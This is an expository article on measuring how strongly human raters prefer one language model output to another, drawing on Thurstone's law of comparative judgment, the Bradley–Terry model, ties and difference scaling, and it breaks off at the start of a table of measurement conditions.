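# Measuring how strongly people prefer one language model output to another: methods from psychophysical difference scaling

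## What it means to prefer one output by more

Developers learn about language models by asking people to compare their outputs, which are the texts a model produces in reply to prompts such as questions or instructions. In the usual procedure, pairwise comparison, a person called a rater reads one prompt and two outputs and picks the better output. This choice does not record preference strength, which is how much better the rater finds one output than the other. A rater who finds one text slightly smoother than the other makes the same kind of choice as a rater who finds one text safe and the other dangerous. Psychophysics, the study of how people perceive physical stimuli, has long tried to measure something closely related, the size of the perceived difference between two lights or two sounds, and some of its methods do not require a physical stimulus.

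### From choices to a reward model

Developers use raters' choices to evaluate and train models. On Arena, a public website used for evaluation, visitors see outputs from two models and pick one or declare a tie. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe for training. Developers collect pairs in which a rater has chosen one output and rejected the other. They then make a reward model by altering a language model to return a single number, or score, instead of text, and train it until the chosen outputs tend to score higher than the rejected ones. Only the difference between the two scores in a pair matters, because training uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns such differences into choice probabilities. Finally, the developers train the original language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This procedure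 made the release of ChatGPT possible and is now one of several stages that follow a model's initial training.

The chosen output is only the better of the two shown, and both may be wrong. In some interfaces, people also rate how much better it is, on a scale of five or eight steps from "A much better" to "B much better". But Lambert notes that developers have often reduced these ratings to a plain choice before training the reward model on them.

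### Three prompts, two verdicts

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example of what gets lost. Two models, A and B, each answer the same three prompts. Suppose every output has a scale value, written Ψ in psychophysics, that represents how good the rater finds it. The gap between two outputs is the difference between their scale values.

| Prompt | What separates the two outputs | Better output | Gap |
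|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A's output corrects a dangerous error | A | 100 |
| Second prompt | B's output has slightly better style | B | 0.2 |
| Third prompt | B's output has slightly better style | B | 0.2 |

B wins two comparisons to one, but A is ahead by 100 − 0.4 = 99.6 when the gaps are added up. Most people would want A, because it does not give dangerous medical advice, even though the count favors B. Counting wins works when all the gaps are about equal, because the count and the sum then agree. It picks the wrong model when one model has many small wins and the other has a few large ones, and Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only choices can always avoid this mistake.

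The numbers in the table are invented. A real study would have to collect the last column from raters, and the question "how strongly do you prefer it?" is more ambiguous than it looks.

### A large gap, a consistent choice, a confident choice

When a rater "strongly prefers" an output, it may mean that the gap in value is large, that the choice is consistent (the rater would make it nearly every time), or that the rater is confident the choice was right.

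People usually choose more consistently between two options when the gap in value is larger. *Beyond choice* (Butler, Isoni and colleagues, 2013) reproduces a case from a 1951 experiment by Mosteller and Nogee, who offered one man gambles with a two-thirds chance of winning a prize and a one-third chance of losing five cents. They offered each prize 14 times. He never took the bet when the prize was 7 cents and always took it at 16. In between, he accepted more often as the prize grew, with an even split at about 10.6 cents. This variation in judgments of the same items from one trial to the next is called noise. A little noise can reverse the choice when two options are close in value, but it almost never does when they are far apart. *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025) reports that the pattern holds from judgments of line length to choices under risk,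 and that the standard economic models of choice have it built in.

The same record also shows a limit of using consistency to measure strength of preference. The man would presumably have accepted a prize of 16 dollars as reliably as one of 16 cents, and liked it much more. Once every choice goes the same way, a stronger preference can't make the choices any more consistent.

Raters can almost always choose the same output even when the difference is minor. If two texts are identical except that one contains a misspelt word, almost any rater who notices the word will choose the clean text every time and without hesitation, but will add that it hardly matters. Whitfill and Slocum compare this pair with one in which one output gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Raters would choose the better output nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so an analyst who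 inferred importance from choice rates would have to call the two improvements equally important. Preference datasets also typically contain only one comparison of any given pair, and an analyst can't tell from a single choice how often the rater would repeat it.

The spelling case is a thought experiment, but experiments with lotteries show much the same pattern. Butler and colleagues had 138 people make 100 choices each and mark on a slider whether the chosen lottery was "slightly better", "better", "much better" or "very much better". One pair offered a 15% chance of £16 against a 15% chance of £15, in a layout that made the advantage easy to spot. Of the 68 people whose answers to this pair they report, 67 favoured the £16, and 39 of those 67 called it only slightly better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found the same pattern without asking people how strong their preferences were. In one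 experiment, only 4 of 103 people changed their choice when they saw a pair with an obviously better lottery again, even though the gap between the two lotteries, estimated from each person's other choices, was tiny. In another of their experiments, 221 people saw seven pairs of lotteries four times each, and a given person changed their choice on a given pair at least once in about a third of cases.

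Alós-Ferrer and colleagues discuss one explanation for why such a small gap produces such steady choices, which is that the noise lies in a person's tastes and not in a separate error for each option. Someone may feel more cautious at one moment than at the next, but they prefer £16 to £15 in every mood. Choices between two nearly identical texts seem likely to work the same way. A rater's opinion of the shared argument and tone may drift during the day, but it changes for both texts at once, so the choice depends only on the misspelt word.

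Confidence also depends on more than the size of the gap. In *Sources of confidence in value-based choice* (Brus, Aebersold and colleagues, 2021), 33 people rated how much they wanted to eat various foods, then were unexpectedly asked to rate them all again. They then chose between pairs of the foods and reported how confident they were in each choice. A choice counted as consistent if it agreed with the person's own average ratings. A larger difference in value made choices both more consistent and more confident. But people whose two ratings of a food had disagreed chose less consistently without feeling any less sure. When both foods were highly desirable, people felt surer of their choice but didn't choose more consistently. If raters of text are like this, a rater who picks between two excellent outputs will report more confidence than one who picks between two poor outputs with the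 same gap.

Raters may also slip from one meaning into another while answering. Twelve of the 67 people who preferred the £16 lottery called it "very much better", although its advantage was only a 15% chance of one more pound. Butler and colleagues suspect that some participants used the slider to show how certain they were, and point out that almost two thirds of the answers at the very end of the slider came from pairs with one plainly superior lottery. That proportion is weak evidence by itself because some of those pairs differed by much more than a pound, but the twelve answers about the £16 lottery are harder to explain as strong preferences.

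### What kind of number a strength is

If a method gave every output a scale value, how we could use those values would depend on the type of scale they formed. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by the changes their numbers can undergo without losing information.

An ordinal scale gives only the order of the items on it. The classic example is mineral hardness, where any numbers that keep the minerals in the same order work equally well. An ordinal scale of outputs can show that X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, but not that the difference between X and Y is larger than the difference between Y and Z.

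On an interval scale, one gap can be expressed as a multiple of another, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures are the standard example. The conversion between them has the form x′ = ax + b, so a rise that is twice as large as another in Celsius is also twice as large in Fahrenheit. If outputs were measured on an interval scale, we could say that the gap on the medical prompt is 500 times the gap on the second prompt, but not that one output is twice as good as another, just as we can't say that 20°C is twice as hot as 10°C.

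That last kind of statement needs a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as length does. It is hard to say where the zero would be for outputs. An empty reply would not work, because dangerous medical advice is worse than no reply. But the gaps between outputs can be added without a zero. Stevens makes the same point about time. Dates form only an interval scale, but the periods between them form a ratio scale, so one period can properly be called double another.

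The three-prompt example requires at least an interval scale. If the medical gap were 0.3 instead of 100, it would still be the largest of the three, but the sum would favour B by 0.4 to 0.3. Deciding which model is better therefore requires knowing roughly how many times larger one gap is than another, not just which is larger. The gaps must also share a unit across prompts. Even with the original medical gap of 100, the verdict would flip to B if the style gaps were measured in a unit a thousand times larger than the medical one.

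Stevens tolerated averaging ordinal numbers as if they were interval ones, because it often gives useful results. He wrote that the error depends on how unequal the steps of the scale are. When the flaws in outputs range from a misspelt word to dangerous medical advice, we should expect the steps to be very unequal.

### Fechner's question

Gustav Fechner founded psychophysics in the nineteenth century by asking how the strength of a sensation depends on the strength of the stimulus that causes it. If a lamp gives off twice as much light, for example, how much brighter does it look? Aguilar, Maertens and Vincent (2026), in *Using simulation to disambiguate transducer and noise*, set out the modern form of the problem, in which a stimulus of physical intensity s produces a perceived magnitude Ψ(s). Researchers can't observe Ψ directly, so they have to infer it from people's responses. These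 responses vary from trial to trial even when the stimulus stays the same, so the models add noise to Ψ.

One of Fechner's approaches starts from differences that people can barely detect. The experimenter shows an observer pairs of lights and asks which is brighter. The just noticeable difference is the difference in intensity at which the observer answers correctly at a set rate, often 75% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. The experimenter can then build a scale of brightness by treating each just noticeable difference as an equal step in sensation and adding up the steps from the faintest visible light.

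The assumption that the steps are equal is the weak point. An observer detects a difference when the gap in Ψ is large enough to stand out from the noise, so the just noticeable difference depends on the noise as well as on Ψ. If the noise doubles, the observer needs twice the gap to reach the same 75%, though the lights look no different on average. Aguilar and colleagues describe the general case. If Ψ rises linearly with intensity and the noise is constant, the just noticeable difference is constant too. If the noise grows with intensity, so does the just noticeable difference, just as it might if Ψ were flattening out. A researcher who has only the detection data cannot tell which has happened. Pairwise choices between outputs have the same ambiguity, because a tired rater and an attentive one may see the same gap in value and still differ in how reliably they choose the better text.

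Detection can't measure the size of differences that are plainly visible. People asked whether white or black is lighter will always answer correctly, and so will people asked whether mid-grey or black is lighter. Their answers don't show that the first difference is larger, although anyone who sees both pairs can tell that it is. The misspelt word and the medical error pose the same problem. Psychophysicists address it with difference scaling, in which observers see three or four clearly distinct stimuli and report which of two pairs shows the larger difference. Observers then judge the size of the difference directly, so researchers don't have to infer it from their mistakes.

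### Measuring without a physical scale

Brightness can be compared with luminance, and loudness with sound pressure, but the quality of a text has no physical counterpart. Researchers were nevertheless applying psychophysical methods to handwriting and English composition a century ago, as the American psychologist Louis Thurstone noted in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*. He proposed extending these methods to social values, but admitted that this would take "compromises that the psychophysicist would not tolerate".

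Thurstone gave a fuller justification in 1954, in *The Measurement of Value*, using the example of judging the excellence of handwriting. People generally agree about which specimens are good, but would struggle to relate that judgment to any measurement of the ink. Asking them to describe how good a specimen is works badly, because people differ widely in how freely they use superlatives. Asking which of two specimens is better avoids this problem. Thurstone supposes that each specimen evokes a somewhat different impression on each occasion, and that these impressions scatter around an average. The average is the specimen's scale value, and the scatter is its noise, which is wider for specimens that are hard to place. From a table of choices between specimens, one can work out how far apart the averages are. Fechner's law, which relates sensation to physical intensity, makes no sense for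 handwriting. Thurstone's reasoning doesn't involve physical intensity, so it applies to handwriting as well as to lamps, and on the face of it to the outputs of a language model.

Without a physical scale, though, the just noticeable difference has no independent unit. In brightness it is an amount of light, which an instrument can check, but in handwriting it can be expressed only in terms of the noise in the judgments. Thurstone uses the spread of judgments about one specimen as his unit, which again makes it hard to tell a large difference in quality from a consistent judge. The experimenter also loses control over the stimuli. An experimenter can mix a grey that lies between two others, but can't produce to order an output halfway in quality between two others, because an output's position on the scale is known only from the judgments that the scale is meant to explain.

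## Thurstonian scaling and the Bradley–Terry model

Thurstone assumed that a handwriting specimen makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it. From this he derived a formula that estimates the gap between two specimens from how often people choose one over the other. The Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to turn raters' choices into reward model scores, is closely related. Both models express the gap in units of the noise in people's judgments, which causes most of their problems as measures of preference strength.

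### The law of comparative judgment

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) begins with one observer who compares the same two specimens many times. The value the observer perceives in each specimen varies between comparisons, following a normal distribution with mean Ψ₁ and standard deviation σ₁ for specimen 1, and mean Ψ₂ and standard deviation σ₂ for specimen 2. Each time, the observer picks the specimen with the higher perceived value.

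The difference between the two momentary values also follows a normal distribution. Its mean is Ψ₁ − Ψ₂ and its standard deviation is √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂), where r is the correlation between the two values from one occasion to the next. The observer chooses specimen 1 whenever the difference is above zero. How often that happens depends only on how many standard deviations the mean lies above zero. Call this number x. Any table of the normal distribution gives x for a given choice rate: 0 for 50%, 0.67 for 75%, 1.28 for 90%. Multiplying x by the standard deviation gives the gap:

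Ψ₁ − Ψ₂ = x √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing of specimens that makes the impressions of any one specimen normally distributed, without claiming to know that impressions are normal. He pointed out that the definition can be tested, because the same spacing should also make the impressions of every other specimen normal.

The formula has too many unknowns to use directly, since every new pair could have its own r. Thurstone listed five cases, each adding to the assumptions of the one before.

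| Case | What it adds | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| I | One person judges each pair many times; r is the same for all pairs | x √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) |
| II | Many people judge each pair once; their impressions of an item are normally distributed across the group | Same as Case I |
| III | r is zero | x √(σ₁² + σ₂²) |
| IV | Noise differs only moderately between items | 0.707 x (σ₁ + σ₂) |
| V | Noise is equal for all items | 1.414 x σ |

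Case V sets r = 0 and both standard deviations equal to σ, so the square root in the general formula becomes √(2σ²), or about 1.414σ. Thurstone thought this version good enough for "rather coarse scaling" but warned against assuming equal noise without testing it.

Setting r to zero also needs justification. A judge in a generous mood will think better of both specimens, which makes r positive. Contrast pushes r toward negative values, because a very fine specimen can make its neighbor look worse. Thurstone expected contrast to be slight for complicated things like handwriting and children's drawings, and concluded that r could safely be set to zero for them.

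Thurstone put Case V through what he called a severe test in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* (1928). He asked 239 students at the University of Chicago which of two nationalities or ethnic groups they would rather associate with, for all 210 pairs of 21 groups. He computed 21 scale values and used them to predict the 210 choice rates. The predictions were off by three percentage points on average. When the same students answered some of the pairs twice, the choice rates differed by about two points, so inconsistent answers accounted for much of the error. The fit was worst for Jews, with an average error of six points. About 15% of the students were Jewish and prejudice was common among the rest, so Thurstone suspected that opinion had split in a way that no single normal curve describes.

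### A worked example

Suppose that raters choose output A over output B 76% of the time, B over C 76% of the time, and A over C 92% of the time. The normal table gives x = 0.71 for 76% and x = 1.41 for 92%. If the three outputs lie on one scale with equal noise, the x values for A over B and B over C should add up to the x value for A over C. Their sum is 1.42, which matches 1.41 within rounding. Multiplying each x by 1.414 gives the gaps in units of σ, so A is about one unit above B, B is about one unit above C, and A is about two units above C.

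The sum might not have matched. If raters had chosen A over C only 80% of the time, x for that pair would have been 0.84, and no three scale values could have reproduced all three rates under Case V. Thurstone later called his unit of measurement "frankly subjective" but valued the method because it allows this kind of check.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive strength π and sets the probability of choosing item 1 over item 2 at π₁ / (π₁ + π₂). The odds of choosing item 1 are then π₁ / π₂. If we define the scale value Ψ as the logarithm of π, the log-odds equal the gap Ψ₁ − Ψ₂. Ernst Zermelo proposed the model for chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*.

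The Bradley–Terry model has many derivations. One of the simplest assumes that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, so if A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 9 to 1. If odds always multiply in this way, the Bradley–Terry model must hold.

In the worked example, a rate of 76% means odds of 3.17 to 1, or log-odds of 1.15. Two such steps make 2.31, or odds of 10 to 1, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts a rate of 91%. Thurstone's model predicts 92.1%, and the raters' actual rate was 92%. With fewer than about two thousand judgments of A against C, it would be hard to tell which model was right.

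The two models differ only in the shape of the noise. Hamilton and colleagues credit Thompson and Singh with a 1967 explanation in which an impression results from many small influences. If the impression is the average of these influences, it follows a normal distribution, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest of them, it typically follows a skewed distribution called the Gumbel, which gives Bradley–Terry. The fitted scales usually look very similar. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) calls the estimates from Bradley–Terry and Case V "nearly identical" and gives easier computation as one reason to prefer Bradley–Terry.

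The two models differ more for choices that almost never vary. If the 76% step is the unit, a pair that raters decide the same way 99.9% of the time is 4.4 steps apart under Thurstone's model and 6.0 steps apart under Bradley–Terry. Nobody knows the shape of the noise in judgments of text that far from the middle, so the estimated size of a large gap depends heavily on which model analysts choose, and they tend to choose for convenience.

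### Choices that never vary

The problem is worse at 100%, because no finite gap produces that rate in either model. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) gives an example in which observers compare three versions of an image, 30 times per pair. They prefer version 2 to version 1 in 27 comparisons, version 3 to version 2 in 23, and version 3 to version 1 in all 30. Converting each rate separately puts versions 1 and 3 infinitely far apart.

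The other two pairs give a more sensible answer. Their gaps, in Thurstone's x, are 1.28 and 0.73, which add up to 2.01 and imply that version 3 would be chosen over version 1 97.8% of the time. At that rate, all 30 choices would favor version 3 about half the time. The unanimous result therefore fits a moderate gap well, but it would fit an enormous one even better, so it sets only a lower bound on the gap.

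How analysts handle unanimous pairs affects the estimated gaps. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated a thousand experiments with known gaps and found that keeping the unanimous pairs made the estimates too large on average, while discarding them made the estimates too small. They got the best results by adding a prior, a mathematical statement that moderate gaps are more likely than huge ones. This is reasonable for images that differ moderately in quality, but it partly determines the answer when the aim is to find out whether a medical error matters ten or a thousand times as much as a clumsy phrase. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk consider scaling from choices especially unreliable once more than 91% of the choices in a pair favor the same option, and they suggest difference scaling for wider ranges.

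Many comparisons of outputs are probably past that point. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, examined HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several people judge the same pair of outputs and rate the strength of their preference from 1 to 3. They withheld one person's judgment at a time, kept the cases in which all the others agreed on the better output, and checked whether the withheld judgment matched.

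| Average strength given by the others | Withheld judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement was a little lower for weak preferences. It did not measurably differ between the middle and strong groups, although the people who gave the labels evidently saw a difference between them. These rates are higher than general agreement would be, because the check left out every case in which the other raters disagreed among themselves.

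### Gap divided by noise

Even when choices do vary, they reveal only the ratio of gap to noise. Khorasani and colleagues write the Bradley–Terry model with a separate noise scale q for each prompt, so that the probability of choosing output 1 is

1 / (1 + e^(−(Ψ₁ − Ψ₂)/q))

If we double both the gap and q, the fraction in the exponent stays the same, and so does every choice probability. Suppose a medical prompt has a gap of 100 and noise of 100, because most raters can't tell which dose is safe. A style prompt has a gap of 0.2 and noise of 0.2, because the raters are careful and the difference is easy to see. Raters will choose the better output 73% of the time on both prompts. A reward model fitted with a single noise level for all prompts will give both pairs the same score difference, and collecting more choices will only make that estimate more precise. Checking whether the gaps add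 up won't reveal the problem either, because they still add up when all the gaps on a prompt are multiplied by the same number.

Thurstone saw the same problem with single items. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* he imagined three specimens of handwriting, A, B and C, each harder to judge than the last. The noise is one and a half times as large for B as for A, and grows by the same ratio from B to C. If B is better than A by one standard deviation of A's noise, and C is better than B by one standard deviation of B's noise, the second gap is one and a half times the first. Judges would still prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time.

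Thurstone wrote that equal noise was plausible for the lifted weights used in laboratories, since the cylinders look alike and careful experimenters even keep them at the same temperature, but he thought it unlikely for English compositions. Language model outputs vary at least as much as compositions do. A short factual answer is easy to judge if you know the fact, while a long essay with some good parts and some bad ones may seem better or worse depending on which part the reader remembers.

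Thurstone's less restrictive cases can be used to estimate how noisy one item is relative to another, but only among items that people compare with each other. Case IV requires at least four items, with every pair compared. This could work for several outputs to one prompt, but each prompt would still have its own unit, because raters normally don't compare an answer about drug doses with a poem. The three-prompt example requires adding gaps across prompts, which is possible only with information besides choices or an assumption that noise is the same everywhere.

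### Adding up just noticeable differences

Fechner's procedure of counting just noticeable differences has the same weakness. Aguilar and colleagues show how large the resulting error can be by simulating observers who perceive brightness very differently but are equally good at telling lights apart.

Suppose perceived brightness grows with the square root of the light for one observer and with the square for another, so that four times the light looks twice as bright to the first and sixteen times as bright to the second. Suppose also that the noise is proportional to perceived brightness, at 5% for the first observer and 20% for the second. Each then needs about 10% more light to notice a difference, at every level. An experimenter who counts these steps will find about 24 between 1 and 10 units of light and another 24 between 10 and 100, and will conclude that the two intervals look equally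 large to each observer. But the second interval looks about three times as large as the first to one observer and a hundred times as large to the other.

Both observers here follow Weber's law, that the just noticeable difference is a constant fraction of the stimulus, but neither follows Fechner's law, that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Thurstone had already pointed out in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the same data can support both laws if the noise is equal for all stimuli. Aguilar and colleagues use these matched observers to test whether difference scaling can distinguish one observer from the other.

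The same error would arise with outputs if raters' judgments of excellent ones were noisier than their judgments of poor ones.

### One judgment per pair

The discussion so far has assumed that we know the choice rates, but most preference data doesn't measure them. After removing ties from two public datasets, Khorasani and colleagues found only one distinct pair of outputs for 6,764 of 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 and for 22,112 of 22,756 in HelpSteer3. Whitfill and Slocum observe that most pairs also get only a single judgment, which makes the rates even harder to estimate.

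According to Hamilton and colleagues, the condition for finite Bradley–Terry estimates is that, however we divide the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one in the other. Two outputs compared once fail this condition because the loser has never beaten the winner. If a dataset had only one such comparison per prompt, fitting each prompt separately would make every estimated gap infinite.

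A reward model avoids this by computing scores from the text, so what it learns from one pair affects its scores for others. Suppose raters judge a thousand pairs of outputs once each, with every pair from a different prompt, and choose the friendlier output 760 times. If friendliness is the only difference between the outputs that the reward model detects, it will learn a score difference of about 1.15 for these pairs, the log-odds of 76%. Single judgments of a thousand similar pairs have in effect replaced a thousand judgments of the same pair.

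The result depends on which pairs count as similar. Each of those thousand pairs may really be a close call. Or all raters might choose the friendlier output in 760 pairs and the other output in 240, because in those 240 the friendlier output contains factual errors that the reward model can't detect. Then every pair has a large gap and almost no noise, but the learned difference is still 1.15. The model's failure to detect errors has the same effect on the scores as indecision among raters, and disagreement between raters with different tastes can have that effect too.

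Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, ask why the Bradley–Terry model works with so few comparisons per output. They derive a rate at which the estimates of a Bradley–Terry reward model, built as a neural network on numerical representations of the text, approach the true values as data accumulate. They also compare ways of training reward models in more than 12,000 experimental setups. They emphasize order consistency, which is whether the scores put outputs in the right order. A reward model can order outputs well and still be badly wrong about the sizes of the gaps between them.

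### Chains of similar items

When choices between distant items are saturated, we can compare each item with its near neighbors, where choices do vary, and add up the small gaps. Thurstone did this with the nationality data. He dropped every rate above 97% or below 3%, computed the gaps between neighbors in the ranking, and arrived at a scale nearly six σ long. Under Case V, fewer than one student in ten thousand would choose the group at the bottom of such a scale over the group at the top, so comparing those two groups directly could not have measured the distance between them.

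However, his three-point error is weak evidence of whether six was the right length. A predicted rate of 99.9% and an actual rate of 99% differ by less than a percentage point, but the gaps they imply differ by a third.

Random error can be small even over a long chain. Suppose the medical gap from the three-prompt example is 500 times the style gap, and that raters pick the better style 76% of the time. Measuring the medical gap would then take a chain of about 500 links. With 100 judgments per link, each estimated gap would typically be off by about a fifth, but errors in different links partly cancel, so the total would be off by less than 1%. Measuring this one pair would require 50,000 judgments. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found in simulations that, for the same number of judgments, comparing only neighbors gives more stable results than comparing every pair, with similar accuracy. They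 recommend it when the experimenter knows the likely order in advance, as with images compressed to different degrees.

This only works if there is a chain whose neighbors are close enough for raters to disagree or waver, and if the noise stays the same along the whole chain. An experimenter can produce the intermediate steps for greys and compressed images. There are two obvious ways to try to produce them for text.

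One way to produce texts that differ slightly in quality is to edit a text gradually, for instance by adding one misspelt word at a time. But raters almost always prefer the copy without the extra misspelling, because their changes of mood affect both texts alike. In Thurstone's general formula, this means that r is close to 1 and the noise in the difference almost disappears. If two unrelated texts differ by 0.4σ and r is 0, raters will choose the better one 61% of the time. If r is 0.99, the same gap will lead them to choose it 99.8% of the time. Under Case V, which sets r to zero, the second gap would appear ten times as large as the first. Thurstone's argument for setting r to zero was about separate specimens of handwriting, and it doesn't apply to copies with a single change. In a chain of small edits, raters would therefore choose the better text nearly every time at each step.

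The other way is to generate many outputs to the same prompt and look for close neighbors. Close pairs seem to be common among ordinary outputs. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) cites earlier work that trained ten reward models on a dataset released by Anthropic. For 83.6% of the pairs, the score difference averaged across the models lay between −0.6 and 2.94, which under Bradley–Terry means that raters would choose the output labeled better between 35% and 95% of the time. These are estimates from reward models, so some of the apparent closeness may come from features that the models missed.

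Even a chain of similar outputs may not put the outputs that matter on a common scale. Suppose one reply recommends the correct drug dose and another a dangerous one. We could write replies that recommend every dose in between, but raters who know the correct dose will always choose the reply closer to it, and those who don't will guess. The choice rates would then measure how many raters know the dose. If we instead link the two replies through outputs that are slightly less accurate but better written, raters may waver because they are weighing accuracy against style, and their choices can form a cycle in which they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

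Existing datasets contain almost no chains of ordinary outputs, so they can't be used to test whether such chains would work. Checking that gaps add up requires comparisons between different outputs that form a closed loop, and Khorasani and colleagues found only one prompt with such a loop among the 22,756 HelpSteer3 prompts. Each chain also links only outputs to the same prompt, so even a perfect chain would not show how the units for different prompts relate.

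### What ties add

Raters could also say when they see no real difference. The version of Bradley–Terry that Liu and colleagues use, which Rao and Kupper introduced in 1967, adds a threshold. A rater chooses an output only if its momentary advantage exceeds the threshold, and otherwise declares a tie. The probability of choosing output 1 becomes

e^Ψ₁ / (e^Ψ₁ + θe^Ψ₂)

where θ is at least 1 and the threshold is its logarithm. With θ = 1 there are no ties. With θ = 3, two equally good outputs tie half the time.

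Liu and colleagues argue that forcing raters to choose makes preferences look weaker than they are. They assume a rater who would have declared a tie picks at random, so half of those picks go to the worse output and pull the choice rate toward 50%. With the tie parameter θ = 3, a true gap of 1 would be estimated as 0.77 and a gap of 5 as about 4.5, so small gaps shrink proportionally more.

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk advise against offering ties, which seems to be the opposite advice. In their simulation, observers could declare no preference, and the analysis counted each tie as half a vote for each side. The estimated gaps came out too small. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because splitting a tie in half has the same average effect as flipping a coin. The remaining difference depends on how people choose when they would rather declare a tie. If they guess blindly, forced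 choice shrinks the estimated gaps. If they still have a faint sense of which text is better, as Thurstone's model implies, forced choice uses information that a tie would discard. Neither paper tests this on people. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated their observers, and Liu and colleagues used language models to label ties.

Ties could also help to separate gap from noise. Suppose that on one prompt raters prefer output 1 in 60% of judgments, prefer output 2 in 10%, and call the other 30% ties. If a second prompt has twice the gap and twice the noise but the same tie threshold, the model predicts 70% for output 1, 15% for output 2, and 15% ties. The two prompts would be indistinguishable without the tie option, but the halved tie rate shows that the second gap is twice as large.

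Ties help only if the threshold for declaring one is a fixed amount of value, the same on every prompt. A rater who declares a tie when the difference is too small to matter might have such a threshold. But if a rater declares a tie when unable to decide, the threshold grows with the noise, so the tie rate doesn't change. Instructions could specify which kind of tie to report, but raters might still use different thresholds for medicine and poetry. Ties also don't help with very large gaps, because nobody declares a tie there.

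The ties that raters do report often go unused. Khorasani and colleagues removed them before training, dropping about 6% of the records in HelpSteer3 and 22% in HelpSteer2.

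## When an ordering of differences gives a measurement scale

People's answers in difference scaling only rank the differences between outputs, but this ranking contains far more information than a ranking of the outputs. If the answers meet certain conditions, they determine an interval scale without anyone having to give a number.

### Plateau's greys

Around 1840, about twenty years before Fechner published his main work, the Belgian physicist Joseph Plateau asked artists to paint a grey exactly midway between black and white. He reported the experiment only in 1872, along with a conjecture about what people can judge. He thought that we can easily tell which of two sensations is stronger and whether the difference between them is large or small, but that we seem unable to say how many times stronger one is than the other (quoted in translation in Reisenzein and Junge, 2024, *Measuring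 the intensity of emotions*).

The painted grey shows how perceived lightness Ψ grows with light. Suppose the white reflects 100 units of light and the black 4. If Ψ grows with the logarithm of the light, as Fechner held, the grey midway between them reflects 20 units, because 20 is five times 4 and 100 is five times 20. If Ψ grows with the square root, the grey reflects 36 units, because the square roots of 4, 36 and 100 are 2, 6 and 10. Unlike a count of just noticeable differences, this calculation doesn't involve noise.

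Plateau's data suggest that the midpoint rises in proportion when the black and the white both get brighter, according to *On Iverson's law of similarity* (Gselmann, Doble and Hsu, 2024). Both laws predict this, so the data don't distinguish between them. Doubling the light moves the midpoint from 20 to 40 under one law and from 36 to 72 under the other. Plateau first proposed a power law, such as the square root, but withdrew it after a colleague ran more extensive experiments, according to *On the measurement of physical sensations* (Laming and Laming, 1996). Fechner preferred to build scales from just noticeable differences, but in *My own viewpoint on mental measurement* (1887) he conceded that bisection also produces equal steps that one can add up.

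An artist asked for a midpoint will always paint some grey, though, and the psychologist David Weiss insisted that researchers verify that people really divide the interval equally. One check is to have the artist bisect each half, then bisect the interval between the two new greys. The result should match the first midpoint. If black is 0 and white is 8, an accurate artist paints 4, then 2 and 6, then 4 again. An artist who always stops 40% of the way up paints 3.2, then 1.3 and 5.1, then 2.8, and the difference between 3.2 and 2.8 reveals the bias.

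### From an order to numbers

The general result concerns any judgments of which difference is larger. Write ab for the difference between outputs a and b, and ab ≿ cd for the judgment that ab is at least as large as cd. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, list eleven conditions on such judgments and on the order of the items themselves. They prove that if all eleven hold, we can give every item a scale value so that

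ab ≿ cd exactly when |Ψ(a) − Ψ(b)| ≥ |Ψ(c) − Ψ(d)|

They also prove that any other such scale Ψ′ has the form Ψ′ = αΨ + β, with α positive, so only the unit and the zero are arbitrary. Squaring the values 0, 4 and 8, for example, would make the two equal gaps between them unequal.

We get the numbers by repeated bisection. One of the conditions is that an item exists midway between any two others, so we can take one gap as the unit, keep halving it, and count how many of the small equal parts fit into any other gap. If 11 sixteenths of the unit fit into a gap but 12 don't, the gap is between 0.69 and 0.75 units. More halving narrows the range.

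Bisection reaches large multiples in few steps. Nine halvings reduce the medical gap of 100 in the three-prompt example to just under the style gap of 0.2, so a rater could in principle link the two with nine intermediate outputs instead of a chain of about 500 close choices. But errors compound with each halving, so a rater whose midpoints are always 5% too high would end with a gap 55% too large.

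Real sets of outputs don't contain a midpoint for every pair. Suppes and Winet acknowledge that six items can't satisfy their conditions exactly, and expect larger sets to come closer. The missing midpoints matter most for large gaps. Four outputs with gaps of 1, 2 and 4 between neighbors produce the same order of differences as four with gaps of 1, 2 and 400. If nothing lies between a dangerous answer and the next worst one, the order shows that the gap is larger than the others combined but sets no upper limit on it.

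### The conditions that judgments can break

Reisenzein and Junge present the conditions in their standard form, from a 1971 textbook by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky. The existence of suitable intermediate items is an idealization that no finite experiment can test. The table gives the main testable conditions. The quadruple condition is a stronger alternative to the sextuple condition.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
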